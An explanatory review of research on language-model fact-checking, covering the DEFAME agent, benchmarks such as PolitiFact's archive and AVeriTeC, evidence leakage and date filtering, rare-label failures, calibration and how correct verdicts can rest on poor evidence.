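DEFAME (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses and runs its own searches. It checks claims with or without a picture, in six stages modelled on how human fact-checkers work. One claim it checked was that a photograph shows Joe Biden kissing his 19-year-old granddaughter, Finnegan Biden.

1. **Plan.** The model proposes as few searches as it thinks it needs. It can search for web pages or images, look for other copies of a picture (a reverse image search), or estimate the country where a picture was taken. Here it chose a reverse image search and a web search for "Joe Biden kissing granddaughter Finnegan Biden".
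2. **Search.** The program runs these and downloads up to three pages for each. The reverse image search found the photograph in a New York Post article.
3. **Summarise.** The model reduces each result to what bears on the claim and discards irrelevant pages. The New York Post reported that Biden had kissed Finnegan, aged 19, at a campaign rally at Clarke University in Dubuque, Iowa. The web search led to articles by the Associated Press and the NZ Herald about the same event.
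4. **Reason.** The model compares the claim with the evidence and states anything that is missing. It noted that the articles confirmed the people, the occasion and the granddaughter's age.
5. **Judge.** It chooses a verdict, in this case "supported". If it answers that it lacks enough information, the program returns to the first stage and plans new searches, for up to three rounds.
6. **Justify.** It writes a one-paragraph explanation with links to the main sources.

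This claim needed only one round, but follow-up searches matter more for others. On ClaimReview2024+, a test that Braun and colleagues built from 300 claims in professional fact-checks, DEFAME's accuracy was 69.7% with up to three rounds, 63.3% with one, and 59.7% without web search.

GPT-4o, the OpenAI model on which DEFAME ran, gave the right verdict on only 35.2% of these claims from memory. Calling every claim refuted would have scored 43%. All the fact-checks dated from after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. One claim was that a picture showed Robert Fico, Slovakia's prime minister, being dragged into a car after being shot. Reasoning step by step without searching, GPT-4o rejected the claim for lack of evidence. DEFAME found reports by CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera that Fico had been shot in Handlová on 15 May 2024 and then moved into a car. The location tool suggested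 Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave this little weight against the news reports.

The loop can also fail in every round. DEFAME searched three times for evidence that a photograph showed fish and a net on power lines after a traffic accident with a fishing boat in August 2020. It reworded its query each time and found nothing, then wrongly labelled the picture out of context. It had treated a failure to find evidence as evidence against the claim, much as GPT-4o did with the Fico picture.

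DEFAME checks a claim in about four minutes for about 13 cents, while a professional needs about a working day. Braun and colleagues say its work does not yet match a professional's. Among 119 errors they examined, the most common problem was confusion between similar labels such as "refuted" and "misleading". In other cases, the evidence was in a video or on a site that the program couldn't read, or the model reached a verdict too early. Accuracy also depends heavily on the underlying model. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it was 47.7% on ClaimReview2024+.

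### Fifteen language models on PolitiFact's archive

Most people who check a claim with AI use an ordinary chatbot, not a purpose-built agent. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues (November 2025), is the largest test of such models on political claims. They collected PolitiFact's checks from 2007 to October 2024 and compared 15 models on the same 6,137 claims. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information".

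Some of the models were standard models that answer directly, and others were reasoning models, which first work through a problem in steps. Some could search the web. The researchers tested every model with and without a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. With the database, the model received the summaries most similar to the claim. The table gives macro-F1 scores, and the last column shows the scores when models received six summaries.

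| Model | Type | Without database | With database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | standard | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B (Meta) | standard | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B (Meta) | standard | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | standard | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (Google) | standard | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | standard | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | standard | 0.25 | 0.80 |
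| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | standard | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | standard | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | reasoning | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | reasoning | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | reasoning | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with search | web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with search | reasoning and web search | 0.25 | 0.88 |
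| GPT-4o mini Search (OpenAI) | web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search (OpenAI) | web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Without search or the database, the models did badly. GPT-4o chose the right rating for 27% of the claims, fewer than the 31% it would have got by always answering "False". Three of the four reasoning models beat their standard counterparts, by 0.06 in macro-F1 on average. The fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored slightly lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

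Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal and made Google's slightly worse, perhaps because the models differed in whether they used what they found. Without the database, GPT-4o Search linked to at least one page in 64% of its answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 14 of 6,137, and Flash Thinking in none.

OpenAI's search models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and the top ten also included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN. To measure the sources' political leaning, DeVerna and colleagues used a scale based on who shared each site's links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, from −1 for sites that only Democrats shared to +1 for sites that only Republicans shared. The citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score, and they leaned left even with PolitiFact excluded.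 Most of the cited sites also had high reliability ratings.

The researchers describe this as a strong liberal bias. But the scale measures a site's audience, and a Senate web page isn't partisan just because Democrats share it more often. DeVerna and colleagues also note that the lean could come from the search system or from a link between accuracy and political leaning among news sources. Either way, Republican users may see little reason to trust answers based on these sources.

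All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so today's chatbots would probably score higher without the database. The scores with the database have a different problem, which comes from the design of the test and would affect any model.

### What the top score measures

DeVerna and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the summaries for the database, and had each one end with PolitiFact's rating, in the form "PolitiFact verdict: False". The database held 24,451 summaries, covering nearly the whole archive that the test claims came from. In 98% of cases, the six summaries most similar to a claim included the one for the article that had checked that same claim, so the model was nearly always given the correct answer.

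GPT-4o's 0.90, the top score among the standard models, and GPT-4o Search's 0.92 therefore measure how well a model can look up a published check, not whether it can check a new claim. The remaining errors also look like copying errors. With the database, GPT-4o Search was nearly perfect on the four middle and upper ratings, but it recognised only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims and probably rated most of the rest "False".

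DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. Their experiment can't establish that, because the summaries included ratings that the models could copy with very little reasoning. Removing the matching article from the database, or deleting the ratings from the summaries, would have made a better test. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

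The 0.76 score for GPT-4o Search without the database has the same weakness. In 46% of its answers, the model linked to PolitiFact's fact-check of the claim. It may have read the fact-check in other cases without citing it.

Looking up published checks is still useful because politicians repeat themselves. A tool that matches a repeated claim to an existing check could answer in seconds, and the scores with the database are good evidence of how well this would work. The tool must also recognise when no check exists. The models did this badly, often giving a rating even when the database search had failed to find the right article.

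### When nobody has refuted the claim yet

A new falsehood may have no evidence against it anywhere on the web. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) illustrates this with the claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill half a million sharks. News organisations would probably report this if it were true, but because it is false, nobody has a reason to publish a denial, at least until a fact-checker takes up the claim. PolitiFact refuted it by tracing it to the mistaken assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

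Glockner and colleagues looked at how the American fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25, such as those that depended on images, and sorted the rest by the main argument against each claim.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that directly contradicts it | 20 | 27% |
| Evidence against the reasoning or source behind it | 35 | 47% |
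| Showing that it came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Noting that no trustworthy evidence supports it | 5 | 7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1% |

Most automated systems at the time relied on evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For about two-thirds of these claims, the fact-checker also had to know where the claim came from. For example, the claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022 misread a piece of tax legislation. The text of the law does not mention the claim, so it refutes the claim only for someone who knows that the speaker was relying on that law. Similarly, the posting date of a conversion ceremony video in the PolitiHop dataset matters only because people presented the video as proof.

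The sample is small, and it was sometimes unclear which argument was the main one. The criticism also applies less to agents such as DEFAME, which can trace a picture to its origin with a reverse image search. Tracing a rumour that spreads as text is harder. Many rumours start on social media, and DEFAME could not read Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok or Reddit because these sites, like some official ones, forbid automated access.

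A web search also cannot supply what experts and press officers tell reporters. PolitiFact's reporters ask the speaker for evidence and interview specialists, so some of the evidence in a fact-check exists only because a reporter asked for it.

### Published checks that give away the answer

Once a fact-checker publishes a verdict, evidence that was missing before is on the web, where programs tested on the same claim can find it. Researchers call this leakage. Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, a large collection that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking sites with Google search results. Among 16,244 false or misleading claims, 69.7% had at least one result that came from a fact-checking site or contained a phrase that suggested a leak. The researchers checked 230 of these results by hand and confirmed 84% as leaks. They also read the results for 100 claims where their automatic search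 had found no leaks, and found leaks for 32.

Blocking the fact-checkers' own sites would not solve the problem, because other sites repeat their findings. For example, search results for the hoax that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group included a Pinterest page that referred to "fake news reports".

Leaked search results can greatly inflate a model's score. Glockner and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict PolitiFact's rating from the search results alone, without showing it the claim. It was right for 59% of the claims with leaked results and 23% of the others. A test that mixes the two groups would make the model seem able to check claims when it can't.

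### Limiting the search by date

Researchers can reduce leakage by allowing only pages from before the claim. This also fits PolitiFact's rule that a rating depends on what people could know when the statement was made. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives an example of how much the date can matter. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory because it considered the claim false. In May 2021, it allowed them again because the idea that the virus had leaked from a laboratory was attracting serious attention.

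DEFAME uses a date limit and a list of blocked fact-checking sites, but neither is fully reliable. In the check of the Biden photograph, one summary included a statement that a version of the story in which the granddaughter was 15 was false, which looks like the finding of another fact-check. The list blocks Associated Press pages only if their address contains "APFactCheck", so other articles from the agency can get through.

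The date filters of search engines are also unreliable. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known and told Google to return only pages from before each question was asked. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. They found four causes:

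- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer stories.** A 2016 article carried a box of related articles with news from December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran up to 2025 listed no war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

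The percentages are approximate because a language model did the counting, and it agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample. The questions were about forecasting, but El Lahib and colleagues point out that DEFAME and other fact-checking research rely on the same kind of filter.

Some forecasting researchers recommend searching saved copies of web pages, frozen at a known date. Stricter filtering of live results can also work. *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting study, audited 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found facts from after the cutoff date in 1.37% of them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) allows evidence only from a list of accountable sites and excludes two fact-checking sites.

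Lu and Setiawan estimated how much evidence published after a claim inflates fact-checking scores. They worked out publication dates for the web pages in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, and gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, 2,513 claims to label as supported or refuted. The model was 78.2% accurate with only evidence dated before the claim and 84.4% accurate with all the evidence.

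Only part of this gap of about six points comes from hindsight. For 54% of the claims, the researchers found no evidence that they could date to before the claim, so the model had to answer without any. For the other claims, the gap was 3.1 points. The 54% figure overstates how often evidence against new claims is missing, because about 60% of the answers in the collection came from pages without a reliable publication date, and some of these pages may well be older than the claim.

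A date limit on searches can't remove what a model learned in training. When Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and gave Qwen3-14B no evidence, its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. With the names in place, it rated the claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true, and without them as certainly false. GPT-2-XL, which was trained on text from 2017 and earlier, showed no such fall. This suggests that Qwen3-14B was relying on memorised events rather than the wording of the claims.

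The obvious remedy is to test a model on claims made after its training ended, and *VeriTaS* (2026) keeps adding new claims for this purpose. But *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from the last quarter of 2025 and found that models could still check some of them using facts learned in training, either directly or by combining several facts.

The safeguards can also make a test harder than real checking. When DEFAME failed on the picture of fish on power lines, it was barred from both YouTube, which hosted the news video the picture came from, and Snopes, which had already identified that video. Anyone running such a tool for the public would have every reason to let it consult Snopes.

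## How often the verdict is right

A fair test of verdicts needs claims that people really made and evidence that was available when they made them. PolitiHop gives the program a finished fact-check, HoVer and EX-FEVER use claims that workers wrote for the datasets, and many collections of real claims contain leaked answers. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presented a dataset that avoids most of these problems, and much recent testing uses it.

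### What AVeriTeC contains

AVeriTeC holds 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had checked. Paid annotators prepared each claim in steps. One rewrote it to stand alone, since nobody can check "we have 21 million unemployed" without knowing the country and the date. Another read the fact-check and broke its reasoning into questions, 2.6 per claim on average. This annotator answered them from web pages published before the claim, without using the fact-check as a source, and chose a verdict. A third saw only the questions and answers, chose a verdict and wrote a justification. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps. This happened for about a quarter of the claims, and the researchers discarded any claim whose verdicts still differed.

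The shares below are for the 500 development claims, on which researchers compare their systems.

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence supports the claim | 24.4% |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim | 61.0% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Sources disagree, or the claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context | 7.6% |
| Not enough evidence | The evidence settles nothing either way | 7.0% |

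Refuted claims dominate because journalists tend to choose false or misleading statements to check. The third label matters most for politics because it covers much of the range between PolitiFact's Mostly True and Mostly False. George Osborne's claim about household income would belong under that label.

### Giving an agent AFP's working rules

Chen, He and Li (October 2026) tested in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* whether an agent does better with the written rules of professional fact-checkers. They took two documents from the news agency AFP, its fact-checking stylebook and an account of its working methods, and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the parts about evidence and verdicts into ten short instruction files for a program. The files cover tasks such as splitting up a claim, judging a source, tracing a quotation and checking a statistic. Their system, SkillCheck, is DEFAME with access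 to these files. At each step the model reads a list of the files and loads only those it needs.

One test claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. DEFAME found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for the armed forces, and wrongly labelled the evidence conflicting. SkillCheck searched for Trump's statements and executive orders, found that state and local governments are mainly responsible for public health, and correctly refuted the claim.

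The table gives results on 491 development claims. Each claim came with a fixed collection of web documents, most of them irrelevant, instead of a live search.

| Model | DEFAME accuracy | SkillCheck accuracy | DEFAME macro-F1 | SkillCheck macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 74.8 | 43.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4 | 74.2 | 41.7 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9 | 76.9 | 46.2 | 47.7 |
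| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 46.7 |

AFP's documents in their original form raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o mini, and the rewritten instructions added another 3.6 for both. Most of the gain came from better searching. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points for both models when the instructions were available only during the search, and using them for the verdict as well added 1.0 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for GPT-4o mini. The extra reading made GPT-4o about six times as expensive to run, at 7 cents a claim. But GPT-4o mini with the instructions was more accurate than GPT-4o without them, at less than half the cost.

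Scores were much lower on the open web. Chen and colleagues tested 199 claims from ClaimReview2024+, DEFAME's own test set, and allowed only pages published before each claim. The instructions raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.1% for GPT-4o and from 56.4% to 62.9% for Qwen3.5. These figures are probably better estimates than 76.9% of how accurate such a system would be on new claims.

### The two labels that programs miss

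The gap between SkillCheck's best accuracy of 76.9% and the accompanying macro-F1 of 47.7 comes from the rare labels. A program that always answered "refuted" would have an accuracy of 61% on the development claims but a macro-F1 of only 19. Chen and colleagues do not publish scores by label, but the four labels' F1 scores must add up to about 191. Scores of 75 for "supported" and 88 for "refuted" would fit the accuracy and leave about 28 for the other two labels together, an average of 14 each.

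Published scores by label show the same pattern. When the dataset appeared, its own test system scored as follows:

| Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Found by the system | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The two rare labels failed for different reasons. The system predicted "Not enough evidence" reasonably well when given gold evidence, perhaps because the questions that annotators had left unanswered were a clue to that label, but very poorly when it had to find its own evidence. It predicted "Conflicting" poorly in both cases.

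Accuracy even rewards a program for ignoring both labels. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024), which describes an entry in the first AVeriTeC competition, compared a version that could use all four labels with one that could answer only "supported" or "refuted". On 200 development claims, the four-label version was right for 41.5% and the two-label version for 72.0%, so the team never used the rare labels. Another entrant, *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), trained a separate model just to detect cherry-picking. It learned nothing useful, because fewer than 7% of the training claims carry the label. In the second competition, no system scored above 0.1 on either rare label, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*

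Newer models do better, though not reliably. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four of them gold evidence for 285 AVeriTeC claims, 150 of which were labelled conflicting.

| Model | Conflicting claims labelled correctly | Conflicting claims called supported or refuted | Accuracy on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 29% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 30% | 87% |
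| gpt-oss-120b | 37% | 48% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 72% | 21% | 68% |

These scores depended on detailed prompting. The instructions listed four situations that call for "conflicting", told the model not to reduce such a case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. When Xu's prompt only named the four labels, each of the four models gave a one-sided verdict on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

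The sample also contains far more conflicting claims than a fact-checker would meet. Mistral Small 4, which found the most conflicting claims, also mislabeled 18% of the supported and refuted claims as conflicting. At the proportions of the development set, it would make nearly three such errors for every conflicting claim it caught.

Xu then asked the models, in a new conversation that did not mention their verdicts, whether the same evidence contained both material support for the claim and material contradiction of it. GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported two sides for only 8% and 12%, respectively. So in most of these errors, the model could find the conflict when asked directly. A system could therefore check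 for conflict in a separate step before giving a verdict, although a simple version of this step also produced more false alarms in Xu's tests.

### Missing evidence and misjudged evidence

Chen and colleagues report that earlier systems were 54.2% to 72.8% accurate with evidence they found themselves, and above 81.6% accurate with gold evidence, which annotators had prepared. The gap suggests that searching causes many of the errors. But these figures come from different systems. Gold evidence is also easier to use than a web page, because annotators have already reduced it to short answers, which sometimes include the fact-checker's conclusion.

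In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues tested a program running Qwen 3.5 9B in two conditions on the same 100 AVeriTeC claims. It was 65.0% accurate when given the annotators' answers and 36.0% accurate when it had to search each claim's full collection of saved web pages. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%, but the program with the annotators' answers did much better on the other labels than that strategy would have.

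The evidence was often missing. Of the 99 claims whose annotators had cited a web page, only 39 had every cited page in the collection, and the model received a passage from every cited page for only six. Letting the program ask follow-up questions or choose its own search tools gave accuracies between 34% and 42%, too close to the original score to count as an improvement. Repeated searches improved DEFAME, and better queries improved SkillCheck, but both ran on larger models, and DEFAME could search the whole web.

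Even with the annotators' answers, the program was still wrong on 35 claims. In 33 of those cases, the model had all the gold evidence. For 22 of the 33, the program answered "not enough information" although AVeriTeC labels the claim supported or refuted.

- **Fourteen were the work of a safeguard.** The model had chosen another verdict, and automatic rules withdrew it because the answer did not meet their conditions. The costliest rule demanded proof of who said what and when if a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared". It withdrew a correct verdict on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it took "states" for a verb of speaking. Without the rules, the program would have been right on 71 claims.
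- **Eight were the model's own choice.** In four cases the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fake news site, and the model objected that this did not disprove the event. Professional checkers often refute claims on such grounds. The other four needed a further step, such as dividing one figure by another to check a percentage.

### What larger models and more agents add

In a companion study from the same month, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the search step. They gave every method the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, a mix of the annotators' answers and answers written for other claims. They chose the claims so that rare labels appeared often enough to measure.

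The study compared single models of different sizes with two ways of using one small model several times. In the first, a vote, the model judged each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and the majority verdict was used. In the second, called a Tribunal, one copy of the model quotes evidence for or against the claim, and a second looks for counter-evidence. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows without knowing what it is supposed to prove, and fixed rules turn these findings into a verdict. If no findings remain, the Tribunal abstains.

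| Method | Correct, of 300 | Supported, of 105 | Refuted, of 105 | Not enough, of 45 | Conflicting, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 |

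Qwen 9B, the smallest of the four single models, was the most accurate because it gave a definite verdict most often. Qwen 27B was right more often when it gave one (81% against 75%), but it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, against 93 for the 9B model. For example, one claim named two men who were sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while Qwen 27B answered "not enough information" because of the missing names.

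The study shows that how readily a model decides on a verdict can matter more than its size. It doesn't show that larger models are worse at fact-checking, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed their instructions on the 9B model, ran all the models in a compressed form and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. All four models are also small enough to run together on one machine, unlike the leading commercial models.

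Repetition helped a little. The vote got ten more claims right than the single model but required processing about five times as much text. Some of the errors it corrects come from the model's inconsistency. In the first of the two studies, the same model changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims when it received identical requests twice.

The Tribunal did worse than one reading by the same model because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single model had judged correctly. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the single model's elsewhere raised the number of correct verdicts to 195, almost the same as the vote at a similar cost. The Tribunal also leaves a record of quotations that a person can inspect.

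Using a model from another company as the auditor did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent. Judging on their own, Qwen 27B and Google's Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them, so a panel of such models would often agree on a mistake. Voting can also override a correct answer. Xu found this with a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. In 13 of the 27 cases where the panel wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on a conflicting claim, two models outvoted one that had not taken a side.

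### When to search again and when to decline

When a program can't reach a confident verdict, it can search again or report that it can't decide. Another search may find missing evidence, but it won't resolve a real conflict between sources, which the program should report to the user.

Programs have trouble detecting that evidence is missing when they have found something on the same subject. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this with 65 FEVER claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. When the program could search only a few dozen passages, those passages contained nothing on the subject of many claims, and it correctly declined to decide 49 claims. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject and correctly declined only 14. Nearly all its errors were definite verdicts.

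In the fixed-evidence study, the researchers also removed the annotators' answers for each claim, leaving only answers written for other claims. Qwen 9B still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and Qwen 27B on 21. Some of these verdicts were right, because the models had learned the facts in training or a passage happened to be relevant. Others had no basis, as when the 9B Tribunal returned "refuted" for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals because of a passage about a prank website called React 365.

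A program could use its own confidence to decide when to search for evidence and when to withhold a verdict. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that can answer "uncertain" and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The model itself decides whether the evidence is sufficient, so the method works only if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

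Expected calibration error measures how far a model's reported confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers group answers by reported confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps. A model that reports 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that models overstate their confidence. The error was 39.4 for GPT-4o mini on HoVer and 23.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of scientific claims.

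They replaced the model's own estimate with two measurements. Certainty is the difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" as the next word. For consistency, the model writes explanations on the assumption that the claim is true, then on the assumption that it is false, and a second model measures how far these contradict each other. A model that knows the capital of Australia will name Canberra under either assumption. Together, the two measurements cut the calibration errors to 20.8 and 12.9. They also determine what the system does next:

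| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer from memory |
| High | Low | Search on the points where the explanations contradict each other |
| Low | High | Work out what information is missing and search for it |
| Low | Low | Search in several rounds, reviewing the evidence after each |

With GPT-4o, this system scored an F1 of 0.76 on false HoVer claims, compared with 0.66 for a system that relied on the model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues did not test it on political claims, where answering from memory is riskier. GPT-4o did badly on the recent claims in DEFAME's test when it could not search, and a model can confidently give the same answer every time even though the facts have changed.

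The certainty measurement also depends on the model giving its verdict first. Many current systems have the model write out its reasoning before the verdict, which settles the answer in advance. When Xu tested such a set-up, the probability of the chosen verdict was always above 0.9999, even when the verdict was wrong.

The models' stated confidence was no better at exposing cherry-picked claims. One AVeriTeC claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but is qualified for people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. Xu's panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. The panel wrongly answered "supported" or "refuted" on 28 claims with conflicting evidence. Its confidence averaged 0.90 on these, against 0.93 when such answers were correct. Withholding every verdict with confidence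 below 0.90 would have left 16 of the 28 errors and cut accuracy on supported and refuted claims from 78% to 65%.

Some tests can't show whether a model declines to judge a claim when it should, because they leave out the claims it should decline. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* dropped every claim that its annotators had called unclear or impossible to evaluate before testing GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the remaining 1,738.

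### How often people disagree

Every score in this section counts a verdict as wrong if it differs from one reference label, but people do not always agree on that label. To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators repeat the research for 100 claims. Agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one in four for four labels, which works out to the same verdict on about 71 claims. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how common each label is, was 0.503, compared with 0.637 for PolitiHop's three labels.

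SkillCheck's best accuracy, 76.9%, is higher than the rate at which two sets of annotators agreed with each other. This doesn't make it as good as a professional, because the annotators were not journalists, and a third person checked the published labels but not the repeated verdicts. However, both sets of annotators could read the same fact-check, so people given only the claim might have agreed less.

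Some machine errors are also disagreements about how much proof a verdict needs. AVeriTeC labels as supported the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. SkillCheck found an estimate of 53.5% for 2022 and a speech by Nigeria's president giving 52% for 2020, but no statistics for 2020, so it answered "not enough evidence". DEFAME accepted the nearby estimate and was marked correct, though a strict editor might well have chosen SkillCheck's verdict.

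Models do worst on the "conflicting" label, which covers cherry-picked claims, and nobody has measured how reliably people assign it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues do not report agreement separately for each label, and Xu began an independent review of the "conflicting" claims but did not finish it. Annotators on HoVer had trouble separating "refuted" from "not enough information". If people often disagree about which claims are cherry-picked, some of the models' errors on that label are errors in the dataset, and better models would not remove them.

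## Why a right verdict can rest on poor evidence

Accuracy measures only whether a program's verdicts are correct, so a program can score well with little or no evidence. It may guess the most common label, recall the claim from its training data, find only part of the evidence, or cite a page that does not support its verdict.

A system that guesses "refuted" will often be right, because fact-checkers mostly choose false claims. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), 71.9% of the 1,000 test claims are labelled "refuted". Correct verdicts can also rest on partial evidence, as on PolitiHop, where the best system's evidence was incomplete for about 70% of its correct verdicts.

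A system can also cite a page that doesn't support its answer. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which some entrants had a language model write an answer and then searched for a web page to cite. For each of the four best entries, the organisers read 20 answers that an automatic check had failed to confirm. The cited page supported all 20 of the winner's answers, and 19, 17 and 12 of the answers from the next three teams.

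An answer can match its source page and still not justify the verdict. The organisers asked members of the competing teams to reach a verdict using only another system's evidence. These reviewers found the evidence insufficient in 68 of 278 cases, but the systems had given a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" in 49 of those 68.

### What models get right without evidence

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models can judge a claim without evidence. The study tested five open models from the Llama and Qwen families on three sets of claims, including FEVEROUS, which draws on text and tables in Wikipedia, and ClimateFEVER, which contains claims about the climate. The models had to choose between "supports" and "refutes", first without evidence and then with the correct evidence. The table gives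 the lowest and highest accuracy among the five models.

| Claims | Claim alone | With the correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 53–64% | 61–65% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% |

The largest Llama model scored 83% on ClimateFEVER without evidence and 84% with it, so the 84% doesn't show that the model checked the claims against the evidence. Part of the 83% is also due to the labels, because roughly seven in ten of these claims seem to have the same label.

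Bernardelle and colleagues attribute the scores models get without evidence to knowledge from training. Some of that success may instead come from the wording of the claims, since a much older BERT system got 63.7% on HoVer without evidence. Either way, the model has no evidence to show readers for its verdict.

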